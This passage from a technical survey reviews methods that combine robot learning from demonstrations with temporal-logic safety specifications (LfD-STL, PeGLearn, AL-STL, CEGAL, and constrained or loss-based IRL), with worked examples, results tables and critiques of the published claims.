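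Summing the robustness values can also hide a violation. A robot that hits an obstacle (−1) while it is five cells inside the edge of its workspace (+5) gets b = 4 for the crash. Scaling both values with tanh still gives a positive sum of about 0.24. Taking the smaller value, as STL does for "and", would avoid this.

The stopping rule works only for invariants. If a designer made "eventually reach the charger" a hard requirement, its robustness would be negative until the robot arrived, and nearly every episode would end after one move.

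When a task has several goals in no fixed order, the algorithm tries every order. For each order, it trains the agent to go from the start to the first goal, from there to the second, and so on. It then joins these legs into one path. An invariant that holds on every leg also holds on the joined path. The algorithm picks the joined path with the highest total robustness with respect to the soft requirements. On a 7 × 7 grid with two goals and two safe but slow demonstrations, the chosen path combined parts of both demonstrations to save time.

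There are k! ways to order k goals, or more than 3.6 million for ten goals. The published procedure trains from scratch for each order, but there are only k² different legs (100 for ten goals), so storing the legs would avoid most of the training.

### Whether the added term preserves the best policy

Puranic and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adding b behaves like potential-based reward shaping and therefore preserves optimality. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, established which extra rewards are harmless. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. A move from s to s′ can earn the extra reward

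F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which policies are optimal. Apart from rescaling the rewards, this is also the only safe form in general: any other addition may make a worse policy look best, unless one assumes more about the MDP.

The proof works because the potentials cancel. Over n moves, the discounted extra rewards add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence the starting state's potential, Φ(s₀), and the other term shrinks to zero if the run never ends. If the run does end, the agent can influence γⁿΦ(sₙ) by choosing where to finish, and *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies this term as the one that can alter the optimal policy. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each move subtracts the potential added by the previous one, but no later move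 subtracts the potential added by the last. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state.

Raw robustness does not have the required form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose for simplicity that b depended only on the cell the robot enters. If the robot can enter that cell from two neighbours, b must be the same for both, so the neighbours must have equal potentials. On a grid coloured like a chessboard, all the white cells must then share one potential and all the black cells another. This would limit b to two values, but distances to an obstacle take many more.

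*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), however, extends the method to potentials that depend on any set of variables, including the agent's history. The potential could therefore be the robustness of the path so far, and the added reward would be γρ′ − ρ, where ρ and ρ′ are the robustness before and after each move. The table compares this term with the published one on the small grid. It gives the discounted total of the added term alone, with γ = 0.99, and includes a robot that moves back and forth forever between the start and the cell above it.

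| Run | Published term b | γρ′ − ρ, potential zero at the end | γρ′ − ρ, potential kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight into the obstacle | −0.99 | −1 | −1.98 |
| Close detour to the goal | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Wide detour to the goal | 7.73 | −1 | −0.08 |
| Shuttling for ever | 100 | −1 | −1 |

With the published term, a robot earns more by staying safe forever than by finishing. If the goal gives a reward of 1 and other cells give 0, the robot earns a total of about 8.66 by taking the wide detour and 100 by shuttling. The graded rewards have a similar weakness even without b. When they rise from 0.2 to 1 along a five-cell path, an agent in the fourth cell can step into the goal for a reward of 1, or move back and forth between the third and fourth cells for a discounted total of about 70. The agents in the experiments did reach their goals, so the code probably contained something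 the pseudocode leaves out, such as a larger reward at the goal.

The correct shaping term, in the middle column, adds the same amount to every run, including the crash. It may help the agent learn faster, but it can't make the best policy any safer than the graded reward already does. This conflicts with another claim by Puranic and colleagues, that b compensates when the method ranks the demonstrations wrongly, because b can correct a wrong reward only if it can change which policy is best. In the right-hand column, the potential stays in place at the end, which breaks the theorem's condition but penalises the crash and favours a safe arrival.

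Puranic's dissertation makes a weaker claim. It says only that the term is similar to potential-based shaping, no longer mentions optimality, and calls the resulting exploration "possibly safer".

Giving up the guarantee can be reasonable. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* deliberately leaves nonzero potentials in terminal states to speed up learning, and relies on the rest of its procedure to recover the optimal policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes another method, which shrinks the extra rewards during training so that they no longer affect the policy by the end. Both methods return to the original reward, so neither would correct a reward that was wrong to begin with. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed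 potential, so it may not hold if the extra reward changes while the agent learns.

### When ending an episode deters violations

Ending an episode when the agent violates a safety requirement deters the agent only if continuing would have earned it a positive total reward. Suppose each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 5, the goal is twelve moves away, and there is a hole next to the start that the agent is required to avoid. Without discounting, walking to the goal yields −7. Stepping into the hole yields −1 and ends the episode, so the best policy is to step into the hole. An extra penalty of more than 6 for the violation would make walking to the goal the better choice.

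Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, prove a general version for deterministic environments with a fixed number of steps. In the original task, the agent must maximise its reward while keeping its total violations within a limit. They modify the task by ending the episode when the violations exceed that limit. If the reward for termination is low enough, the best policy for the modified task is also the best for the original. How low it must be depends on the other rewards, so the designer still has to find a suitable value.

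They also distinguish tasks in which the limit does not affect the best policy from tasks in which it does. A simulated walker that has to move forward as fast as possible does best by staying upright anyway, so ending the episode when it falls mainly saves time. A robot that could take a shortcut across lava would do so unless penalised, so the termination reward determines whether the best policy takes the shortcut.

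In LfD-STL, an agent that crashes on a well-graded route loses the rewards further along it. This deterrent is weaker in regions that no demonstration visited, where the rewards are zero. Along an incomplete run with a negative score, the agent can even have an incentive to crash, because ending the episode avoids further penalties. The FrozenLake experiments add another difficulty because Puranic and colleagues moved the holes after recording the demonstrations. A hole might then lie on a cell that has a reward of 0.8 from the old demonstrations. The agent would receive 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 for entering it, so it would avoid the hole mainly because of b and the rewards it would lose, while the reward from the demonstrations would encourage it to enter.

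Early termination makes training more efficient because the agent doesn't explore what lies beyond a violation. Sun and colleagues measure this by regret, the reward lost during learning compared with the best policy. When forbidden states are absorbing, ignoring them can reduce the worst-case regret by a factor of at least |S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1), where |S| is the number of states and |S_c| the number of forbidden ones. For 100 cells with 30 holes, the factor is about 1.4. However, short episodes keep the agent near the start. Sun and colleagues address this with a learned context variable that helps the policy generalise across states. Demonstrations might also help by showing a rewarded route through the dangerous region. Because the episode ends only after a violation, early termination doesn't prevent a physical robot from hitting a wall during training.

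On a 5 × 5 grid, maximum causal entropy IRL needed at least 60 optimal demonstrations to approximate the true reward, whereas LfD-STL recovered a more accurate reward from two good demonstrations and one bad one. On the larger FrozenLake map, IRL needed 800 demonstrations and LfD-STL needed 5. The gap reflects the information in the formulas, which LfD-STL was given and IRL had to infer from the demonstrations alone. The experiments tested only the whole method, so they don't show how much b or early termination contributed separately. When 20% of moves went in an unintended direction, the trained policy reached the goal in about 81% of 100 trials. Puranic does not say how many of the failures were collisions.

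### Learning the priorities from the demonstrations

The weights in LfD-STL come from a priority graph that the user draws. Puranic and colleagues proposed PeGLearn (Performance-Graph Learning) in 2022 to infer the graph from the demonstrations. It has three steps:

1. For each demonstration, the algorithm sorts the specifications by their scores. It draws an arrow from a higher-scoring specification to a lower-scoring one if the gap is at least a small threshold ε, and labels the arrow with the gap.
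2. It averages the labels over all the demonstrations. The combined graph can contain arrows in both directions between two specifications, if some people did better on one and some on the other.
3. For each pair, it subtracts the smaller label from the larger, keeps the arrow in the direction of the larger, and deletes it if the remainder is below ε.

The resulting graph never contains a cycle. Without the thresholds, the remainder for each pair would be the difference between the two specifications' average scores, and ranking by average can't produce a cycle. The thresholds could create one by dropping small gaps, but applying the same ε again in the last step removes at least one arrow from any such cycle. The algorithm then computes the weights from the graph as before.

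PeGLearn therefore gives the highest priority to whatever the demonstrators did best. This works if people do best at what they care about most, and Puranic and colleagues assume that the demonstrations accurately reflect the demonstrators' intentions. That assumption fails when a demonstrator has an accident. The table shows the results of applying PeGLearn, with ε = 0.1, to the two runs from the earlier grading example, in which one driver goes through the obstacle.

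| Specification | Good run | Bad run | Average | Hand-drawn weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the obstacle (hard) | 0.5 | −1 | −0.25 | 3 | 1 |
| Reach the goal (soft) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 3 |
| Arrive quickly (soft) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |

The collision makes obstacle avoidance rank last. After the softmax, the bad run scores 0.491 instead of −0.451. LfD-STL assigns a bad run's score to its violating states, so the obstacle receives a positive reward. If more people recorded the same good run, avoidance would rank above speed only once there were seven good runs for the one bad run. With five or six, its lead would be smaller than ε and the two would tie. Avoidance would never rank above reaching the goal, because even the good driver scored higher on reaching the goal. A safer version might rank every hard requirement above every soft one and learn only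 the order within each group.

In experiments, the learned graphs worked about as well as hand-drawn ones. On grids where 20% of moves did not go as intended, policies succeeded in 80% of 100 trials when trained with learned graphs and 81% when trained with hand-drawn ones. In a harder test, a simulated MiR100, an industrial mobile robot, had to reach a goal while avoiding three obstacles. The positions of the robot, the goal and the obstacles changed in every episode. Puranic and colleagues took 30 demonstrations from a partly trained agent, and half of these demonstrations ended in a collision or ran out of time. They trained new agents on either the inferred reward or one designed by an expert.

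| Training algorithm | Success with inferred reward | Success with expert reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 79% | 81% |
| D4PG | 90% | 93% |

With 100 trials per policy, gaps of two or three percentage points could be due to chance. Training on the inferred reward clearly improved on the demonstrations, only half of which succeeded. However, the inferred reward still depended on the expert, because the agent that produced the demonstrations had trained on an expert reward. The success rates also count both collisions and late arrivals as failures, so they do not show whether the learned priorities were safe.

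A user study tested whether people would order the specifications the same way as an algorithm. One of the researchers recorded 15 drives in CARLA, a driving simulator, with five in each of three driving styles. The specifications were to stay within about 0.3 metres of the lane centre, keep to the speed limit, and keep a safe distance from the car in front. The 146 participants each watched the videos of one style, rated how well the driver met each specification, and ranked the specifications based on the driving. Puranic and colleagues then measured the share of positions in which each participant's ordering differed from the algorithm's.

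PeGLearn's average error was 0.475. Random orderings had an error of 0.660, close to the two-thirds expected by chance, and a combination of K-means clustering and a support vector machine, two standard methods, did worse than chance at 0.724. Both differences from PeGLearn were statistically significant (p < 0.001). PeGLearn's orderings therefore partly matched people's judgments, although they differed in almost half the positions. Because the participants were judging driving they had watched, their agreement is better evidence that PeGLearn identifies what a driver did well than that it identifies which rule matters most.

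The surgical data illustrate the same distinction. An expert's ratings from 1 to 5 replaced the STL scores, because even surgeons would struggle to write a formula for a well-tied knot. The data covered eight surgeons, three tasks and six criteria, including "respect for tissue", which concerns the force surgeons apply. In knot-tying, surgeons at every level of experience scored highest on the quality of the final product and on efficient movement. The most experienced surgeons scored higher on overall performance than on respect for tissue. Puranic and colleagues suggest that experts optimise for flow and overall performance because they often operate several times in a row. But the lower score could also mean that gentleness is harder to perfect, and few patients would want a robot to treat it as less important. Puranic and colleagues produced only graphs from these data and did not train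 a surgical policy.

### Updating the reward and the policy together

Up to this point, the reward stays as it is once the algorithm has inferred it, even if the agent finds a better route than any demonstrator did. In 2023 Puranic and colleagues introduced AL-STL, in which the agent's own runs help to revise the reward. ("AL" stands for apprenticeship learning, which infers a reward and a policy together.) The method scores a run τ by its performance-graph advantage,

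PGA(τ) = Σᵢ ρ(φᵢ, τ) − λ Σᵢ<ⱼ |ρ(φᵢ, τ) − ρ(φⱼ, τ)|, with 0 ≤ λ < 1.

The first sum rewards total robustness, and the second penalises uneven performance. Puranic and colleagues compare two runs with robustness values of (3, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1). Both total 4, but the pairwise differences add up to 6 for the first run and 2 for the second. With λ = 0.5, the first run scores 1 and the second, more even run scores 3.

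The sums treat all specifications alike, including hard requirements, so it is unclear whether the objective can favour a run that violates a hard requirement. In the ideal case, every specification reaches the same maximum and the graph has no arrows left.

The algorithm stores the best runs so far in a set called the frontier, which initially contains the demonstrations. In each cycle:

1. PeGLearn infers a graph and a reward from the frontier.
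2. The agent trains on this reward, with the PGA as a bonus or as part of the training objective.
3. The new policy produces several runs, called candidates.
4. If the candidates have a higher average PGA than the frontier, the algorithm pools the two sets and keeps only the runs that beat the frontier's old average. The designer can also compare minimums or maximums.

Puranic and colleagues prove that the frontier's average rises at each such update, which follows almost immediately because the algorithm discards everything at or below the old average. The rise is weaker evidence that the policy has improved, because an erratic policy can produce a few lucky runs that enter the frontier. Most of the experiments also used a simpler rule that replaces the whole frontier with the candidates, typically five runs at a time.

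The paper also claims that multiplying rewards by a constant or adding a constant to them leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding a constant is harmless if every run has the same length or never ends, but it can change the best policy if reaching the goal ends the episode. For example, a reward of −1 per move encourages the robot to reach the goal quickly, but adding 2 to each reward gives it +1 per move and encourages it never to reach the goal.

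Each experiment started from five demonstrations generated by an agent trained on an expert reward. The published version by Puranic and colleagues reports success rates for four tasks, each measured over 100 test runs. The earlier preprint also included two reaching tasks.

| Simulated task | Successful demonstrations | Success of trained policy | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an arm or a surgical needle-driver to a target | – | over 99% | – |
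| Place a cube | 4 of 5 | 96% | – |
| Open a door | 3 of 5 | 100% | – |
| Drive to a goal among hazards | – | 98% | 28% |
| Close a drawer beside an unsafe zone | 4 of 5 | 100% | 19% |

In the cube task, the formulas require only that the cube reach the target in time. Through the loop, the agent learned to lift the cube when the target was in the air and to push it when the target was on the table. Puranic and colleagues present this as behaviour that the demonstrations may not have contained.

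The preprint lists five demonstrations for AL-STL and 16 to 100 for the other methods. Some of this gap comes from how it counts demonstrations. For opening the door, it lists 16 for OPIRL, an inverse reinforcement learning method, but also reports that OPIRL worked with as few as four, though its training was less stable. AL-STL also had formulas that measured the remaining distance to the target, which gave it guidance that demonstrations alone would not.

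The last two rows are the most relevant to safety. The robot incurs a cost when it crosses a hazard, and one specification required keeping this cost below a threshold at all times. The nonzero averages show that the trained robots still crossed hazards. Puranic and colleagues report that the driving policy matched both an expert reward and a leading imitation method on success and cost, with a fifth of the demonstrations and half the training steps. The formulas therefore saved data and training time here but did not make the robot safer than the alternatives.

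### Grading plans written by language models

The same idea can supply training data for language models. Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, have a language model write plans for a task, such as crossing a junction, and check them against temporal-logic rules. They rank the plans by compliance and use the rankings as preference data, so people don't have to compare plans by hand. The plans serve as demonstrations, but the learner writes them itself. Checking a plan against a model of the environment can also cover situations that no single recorded run would include.

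However, a ranking carries less information than a robustness score, because it orders two plans without showing how much better one is or whether either is acceptable. If both plans run a red light, the model still learns to prefer the one that breaks fewer of the other rules. Counting satisfied rules would also bring back the priority problem, because a plan that breaks one collision rule would rank above a plan that breaks two signalling rules.

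## Imposing the specification as a constraint on the policy

LfD-STL turns its formulas into part of a reward, so the agent weighs a collision and progress towards the goal on a single scale. Another group of methods applies the formula to the policy itself. Among the policies that satisfy the formula, the learner looks for the one that imitates the demonstrations best:

minimise the difference between π and the demonstrations, subject to π satisfying φ.

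The argument for imposing the specification as a constraint is that safety should not be traded for closer imitation. Demonstrations are noisy evidence about matters of degree, such as how fast to drive or how widely to turn, so a learner can reasonably average over them and accept a small error. But the designer already knows that the robot must stay out of the hole, and in a constrained problem, no improvement in imitation can offset a violation. The constraint also covers everything the policy might do, including in states that no demonstration visited, while grading the demonstrations covers only the recorded behavior. If a designer later decides that a 20% chance of entering a danger zone is too high, they can lower the limit without collecting new demonstrations.

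### Checking a learned policy

When moves can go wrong by chance, a useful policy often cannot promise never to enter a danger zone. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, therefore write the requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). This logic has two kinds of formula. A path formula ψ describes a run, for example "φ₁ until φ₂ within k steps". A state formula such as P≤p [ψ] holds in a state if the runs that start there satisfy ψ with probability at most p. Their main grid requirement is

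P≤p* [true U≤64 unsafe],

which limits the chance of entering an unsafe cell at any time in the first 64 steps to p*.

Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with known probabilities. A model checker, a program that tests a model against a formula, can then compute the chance of a violation. Let xⱼ(s) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within j steps from s. It is 1 in every unsafe state. In the other states, x₀ is 0 and

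xⱼ₊₁(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) xⱼ(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Repeating this 64 times gives the answer for every starting state, and it accounts for rare runs that a simulation might miss.

If the policy fails, the checker can supply a counterexample. For a probabilistic requirement, the counterexample is a set of runs, because one bad run does not show that bad runs are too common. Suppose a robot passes three cells beside a hole and has a 5% chance of slipping into it from each. The three runs that end in the hole have probabilities of 5%, 4.75% and about 4.5%, for a total of about 14.3%. If the limit is 10%, the smallest counterexample contains all three runs, because the two most likely total only 9.75%.

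Safe demonstrations can still produce an unsafe policy, as Zhou and Li's 8 × 8 grid example shows. The robot crosses from one corner to the opposite one, and 20% of its moves are random. The expert's policy had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell, but all 10,000 demonstrations avoided these cells. Ordinary apprenticeship learning identified the goal from them but treated the unsafe cells like their neighbours, and its policy had an 82.6% chance of entering one. When Zhou and Li limited this chance to 20% or 5%, their method found policies with chances of 19.0% and 4.2%, respectively. Both policies are safer than the expert's, an improvement that imitation alone gives no reason to expect.

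### Feeding counterexamples back to the learner

Their method, counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning (CEGAL), extends an algorithm by Abbeel and Ng. The older algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies. It finds the feature weights ω under which the expert outperforms every candidate by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. CEGAL adds a second margin, between safe policies and counterexamples:

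maximise over ω the minimum of ω · [k(μ_E − μ_π) + (1 − k)(μ_π̃ − μ_cex)].

Each μ is a vector of expected feature totals. μ_E belongs to the expert, μ_π and μ_π̃ to safe policies found so far, and μ_cex to a counterexample. The minimum is over all the stored policies and counterexamples. The number k, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between staying close to the expert and staying away from the counterexamples. At k = 1 the method is ordinary apprenticeship learning. The loop works as follows:

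1. Start from a policy that is known to be safe, even a useless one such as staying in the first cell. Learn another policy by ordinary apprenticeship learning.
2. Check the newest policy against the formula.
3. If it passes and its feature totals are within ε of the expert's, return it. If it passes but is further away, store it, make the current k the new lower limit for k, and reset k to 1.
4. If it fails, store a counterexample and move k part of the way down to its lower limit. If k is already within a small distance σ of that limit, stop and return the stored policy closest to the expert.
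5. Find new weights, compute the best policy for them and go back to step 2.

In the experiments, each failure halved the distance between k and its lower limit, and σ was 0.00001, so about 17 failures in a row would end the search. Each success raises the lower limit by at least half of σ. Zhou and Li prove that the loop must end, since the limit cannot exceed 1. Their proof allows up to 200,000 successes, so it bounds the running time only loosely. They capped their experiments at 50 iterations.

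The algorithm returns only a policy that has passed the check, so the result always satisfies the formula on the model. The weight k guides the search but does not affect whether a policy is accepted, so a bad choice of k can slow the search or worsen performance but cannot make the result unsafe. The theorem guarantees much less about performance, only that the result is at least as close to the expert as the initial policy, which may simply stand still.

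Zhou and Li experimented on the cart-pole task, in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced for up to 200 steps. They required that the pole never lean more than 20 degrees while the cart was more than 0.3 units off centre on the same side. They used 2,000 demonstrations, all safe and all lasting the full 200 steps.

| Policy | Computed chance of violation | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
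| Ordinary apprenticeship learning | 49.1% | 165 |
| Safest possible policy | 0.0% | 8 |
| CEGAL, limit 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| CEGAL, limit 25% | 9.3% | 136 |
| CEGAL, limit 20% | 17.2% | 122 |
| CEGAL, limit 15% | 6.9% | 118 |
| CEGAL, limit 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| CEGAL, limit 5% | 0.04% | 83 |

The safest policy lets the pole fall before the cart can leave the centre, so demonstrations are needed alongside the formula. Safety limits from 30% down to 10% reduce balancing time by between 18% and 28%. The policy found under the 10% limit is safer and better at balancing than the one found under the 30% limit, even though the 30% limit would also have allowed it. CEGAL therefore finds a reasonably good safe policy, but not necessarily the best one.

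Zhou and Li measured the balancing times over 5,000 simulator runs but computed the chances of violation on an MDP they built from sampled data. They don't report how often the policies broke the rule in the simulator.

In the mountain-car task, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley within 66 steps, and Zhou and Li set speed limits near both edges. Ordinary apprenticeship learning took 54 steps, with a 69.2% chance of speeding. With that chance capped at 30%, CEGAL took 64 steps and had an 18.9% chance of speeding. With a 20% cap, the chance fell to 4.9%, but the car never reached the top in time. The expert had averaged 40 steps over 2,000 demonstrations without speeding once, so the task seems to allow a fast and safe solution. The obstacle was more likely the learner's features or its approximate model.

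### Writing the formula into the optimisation

CEGAL uses the formula as a test that a finished policy passes or fails. Kyriakis, Deshmukh and Bogdan (2022), in *Learning from Demonstrations under Stochastic Temporal Logic Constraints*, instead make it part of maximum causal entropy IRL:

maximise E[−Σₜ βᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

subject to f(π) = f(D) and π satisfying φ.

Here f(π) denotes the policy's expected feature totals, f(D) denotes the averages from the demonstrations, and β is a discount factor. Without φ, this is the ordinary method.

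The formula φ is in stochastic temporal logic (StTL), whose atoms are statements about probability at a single time, such as P(Sₜ ∉ F) ≤ ε. This atom means that the chance of being outside the region F at time t is at most ε. Putting "always" in front of it limits the chance at each step, whereas the PCTL requirement above limits the chance over the whole run. To evaluate an atom, the algorithm carries the distribution over states forward,

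pₜ(s) = Σ pₜ₋₁(s′) P(s | s′, a) π(a | s′),

summing over earlier states s′ and actions a, and then adds up the probability that lies outside F.

Suppose that each atom, at each time, amounts to a few linear inequalities on the policy's parameters θ. An "and" requires all the inequalities to hold together, so the algorithm adds them to one list. "Always" is an "and" over time, so it only adds more linear inequalities to the list. The allowed region therefore stays convex, meaning that the line segment between any two allowed points is also allowed, and solvers handle such regions well.

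A requirement containing "or" is harder to impose because the policies that satisfy it can form separate regions. For example, a specification might require the robot to end up at charger A with probability at least 95%, or at charger B with probability at least 95%. Always going to A satisfies this, and so does always going to B, but a half-and-half mixture reaches each charger with probability 50% and satisfies neither part. The solver therefore needs a binary variable, either 0 or 1, to select one of the two regions. "Eventually" is an "or" over time, so it needs a binary variable for every step at which the event could happen. With ten possible arrival times for each of two goals, there are already 100 combinations to consider.

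A formula built only from "and" and "always" therefore needs no binary variables at all, and invariants are the cheap case. This is convenient for safety, since hard requirements typically have the form G ψ. (The general count that Kyriakis and colleagues give, N_d + (N_u + 3)T for N_d "or" operators, N_u "until" operators and a horizon of T steps, would leave 3T binary variables even here, so it cannot be meant for this case.)

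The atoms are nonlinear because pₜ multiplies the policy's choices at successive steps. Kyriakis and colleagues approximate them with cutting hyperplanes, flat boundaries in parameter space. Their algorithm first solves the problem without the formula and checks whether the resulting policy satisfies it. If the policy fails, the algorithm finds, for each atom, a central point of the region where the atom holds and uses that point to draw a boundary that should exclude the failed policy. It then combines these boundaries according to the formula's structure and solves the problem again, repeating until a policy passes.

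The published constraint looks wrong. It is θ · (θ* − θ_c) ≤ 0, where θ* is the failed policy and θ_c the central point, so its boundary passes through the origin wherever those points lie. With a single parameter, θ* = 3 and θ_c = 1, it becomes 2θ ≤ 0, which excludes both points. Presumably the boundary should pass between them. Even then, a flat boundary can exclude some safe policies when the true boundary between safe and unsafe policies is curved. Any policy the algorithm returns satisfies the formula on the model, because the loop ends only when the check succeeds. Zhou and Li prove that their loop ends, but Kyriakis and colleagues give no such proof.

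The test used a 5 × 5 grid with a goal in the corner opposite the start, a hole in a third corner and an "attractor" in the fourth. One formula required the chance of being within one cell of the hole to be at most 10% at every step. The other required at least a 90% chance of being at the attractor at some step. The table gives the robustness of each formula for four learned policies.

| Formula | No constraint | Hole constraint | Attractor constraint | Both |
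|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the hole | −0.44 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Visit the attractor | −0.25 | 0.07 | 1.44 | 0.28 |
| Both | −0.23 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 1.07 |

For the combined formula, the constraint raises robustness from −0.23 to 1.07. On an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles and two alternative goals, it raises robustness from −0.25 to 1.21. The sizes of these scores are harder to interpret than their signs. If a conjunction took the smaller of its two parts' scores, as in STL, the first pair would be −0.44 and 0.15. The scores also cannot be differences in probability, because a probability that must stay below 10% can be below that limit by at most 0.1. Under either scoring, the policy violates the formula without the constraint and satisfies it with the constraint.

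If the demonstrators were unsafe, there may be no policy that both matches their feature totals and satisfies the formula. Both methods then prioritize the formula over imitation. Zhou and Li drop the requirement to be within ε of the expert if they cannot meet it safely. Kyriakis and colleagues keep the formula as a constraint and move feature matching into the objective, which penalizes mismatches.

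### Adding the formula to the loss

*Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information* (Wen, Papusha and Topcu, 2017) also includes the formula as a weighted term in the loss. The method chooses reward weights that minimize the sum of two terms. The first is lower when the demonstrated actions are more likely. The second is the policy's probability of completing the task, summed over starting states and multiplied by a negative constant. The paper describes the task in co-safe LTL, the class of formulas that a finite run can prove true. "Always avoid red cells" is outside this class, so the paper instead requires the robot to avoid red cells until it reaches the final goal. A small automaton tracks which parts of the task are done, and the policy chooses actions based on the grid cell and the automaton state.

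On a 10 × 10 grid, the robot had to visit two green cells and finish at a yellow one. The demonstrations never entered the upper right corner. Without the formula, the learner gave negative weight to avoiding red cells. The automaton alone helped, but success was still least likely in the corner without demonstrations. With the extra term, the probability of completing the task was at least 0.962 from every start and 0.999 on average, while the demonstrations became only slightly less likely under the policy. However, the 0.962 minimum was a result of training, not a requirement set in advance. A designer who needs 0.99 would have to find suitable constants by trial and error.

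Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, learn the movement itself, so they don't need a transition model. A neural network takes the gripper's starting pose and the positions of objects, and outputs the weights of a dynamic movement primitive, a set of equations that guide the gripper to its goal along a learned curve. The training loss is the squared distance from the demonstrated path plus η times a constraint loss.

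The constraint loss for "a ≤ b" is a − b if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Larger formulas combine these losses by maximum and minimum, roughly like robustness with its sign reversed, except that extra clearance does not reduce the loss further, so only imitation matters once the path is safe. Innes and Ramamoorthy smooth the maximum and minimum for gradient-based training. They show that zero loss implies satisfaction as the smoothing approaches zero. At the smoothing strength they used, the published smooth minimum over 100 equal losses is about 0.023 too low, so a path that stayed 0.023 short of its target throughout would have zero loss.

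| Task | Constraint loss without formula | Constraint loss with formula | Imitation loss without formula | Imitation loss with formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an obstacle | 0.0695 | 0.0003 | 0.0046 | 0.0127 |
| Visit two points | 0.1257 | 0.0228 | 0.0035 | 0.0228 |
| Stay within bounds | 0.0272 | 0.0002 | 0.0048 | 0.0079 |
| Stay below a speed | 0.0098 | 0.0090 | 0.0040 | 0.0045 |
| PR-2 robot, pouring | 0.0833 | 0.0038 | 0.0033 | 0.0293 |
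| PR-2 robot, reaching | 0.1143 | 0.0104 | 0.0059 | 0.0710 |

Most of the constraint losses fell sharply, but none reached zero, and the speed limit made almost no difference. If the remaining loss of 0.009 is close to the largest excess over the limit of 0.015, the movement was still about 60% above the limit at its fastest.

In the pouring task, a person steering the robot tended to tip the cup too early, so the formula required the cup to stay upright while it was far from the container. The learned movement corrected some of the tipping, but it also brought the cup close to the container sooner, where the requirement no longer applied. This satisfies the formula and may be perfectly good pouring, but it shows that the learner satisfies a formula in whichever way departs least from the demonstration, which may not be what whoever wrote the formula intended.

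The losses above apply only to the training inputs. To cover nearby inputs, Innes and Ramamoorthy added an adversarial step that searches around each training input for a variation likely to break the rule, then trains the policy on that variation. This reduced the average loss on 20 unseen inputs from 0.0022 to 0.0002 for staying within bounds. The improvement was proportionally smaller for avoiding an obstacle, from 0.0272 to 0.0192.

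Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, bring the same idea to transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Their networks learn from recorded runs to predict the next state, action or reward. During training, the network generates continuations, a differentiable automaton estimates the probability that they satisfy the formula, and the loss becomes

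α × (−log of that probability) + (1 − α) × (prediction error).

They need no separate model of the environment, but they evaluate the formula on runs the network predicts. On a grid with bombs, the behavior of a Decision Transformer-type network trained with the rule G ¬bomb varied greatly with α.

| α | Hits a bomb | Reaches a goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | always | never |
| 0.6 | never | never |
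| 0.8 | never | always |

A designer could not have predicted the results for 0.8 from those for 0.4. The same rule and weight helped a Trajectory Transformer much less, reducing its rate of hitting bombs from 64.7% to 47.0%. *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) raises the general objection that learned controllers are easier to compute but by themselves "lack strict guarantees on specification satisfaction". Its method adds a correction step that runs while the controller is in use.

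### Models, states and solver time

The methods of Zhou and Li, Kyriakis and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues treat the formula as a true constraint, but they require transition probabilities as input. These probabilities can be estimated from samples, as Zhou and Li did for cart-pole, but the proof then applies to the estimated model rather than to the system itself.

The number of states must also be finite. A robot arm with six joints and only ten positions per joint has a million states. Manganaris and colleagues say it is unrealistic in most cases to assume a faithful discrete model. They observe that researchers have tested most policies from specification-guided IRL only in simple discrete worlds or classic control problems, while policies trained with the formula in a cloning loss have run on real robots.

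Computing time grows with the number of states. The main steps of one CEGAL iteration took about 1.4 seconds on a grid of 64 cells and 57 seconds on one of 4,096, so 50 iterations on the larger grid would take about 47 minutes. Kyriakis and colleagues found that the extra time their constraint required grew about linearly with the grid's side length, for sides of up to 64 cells. They did not count the time spent solving the underlying entropy problem.

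*Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) best addresses the problem of scale. Its method maximises causal entropy and matches the demonstrator's expected return, subject to an LTL formula holding with at least a chosen probability. It also allows the robot to see only part of the state, which makes the problem much harder. The algorithm repeatedly solves a linear approximation of the problem around the current policy and verifies the result. It handles tens of thousands of states, whereas most earlier methods for partial observation handled tens. The formula helped most when there were few demonstrations. The resulting policy is only locally optimal, and the method still needs a model.

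### Constraining a policy that is already trained

Recent work often starts from a large trained policy and imposes the formula when the policy is used. A common choice is a diffusion policy, which learns from demonstrations to turn random noise, step by step, into a short sequence of actions. Diffusion policies can reproduce several styles of behaviour from the same data, and one of those styles may already be safe.

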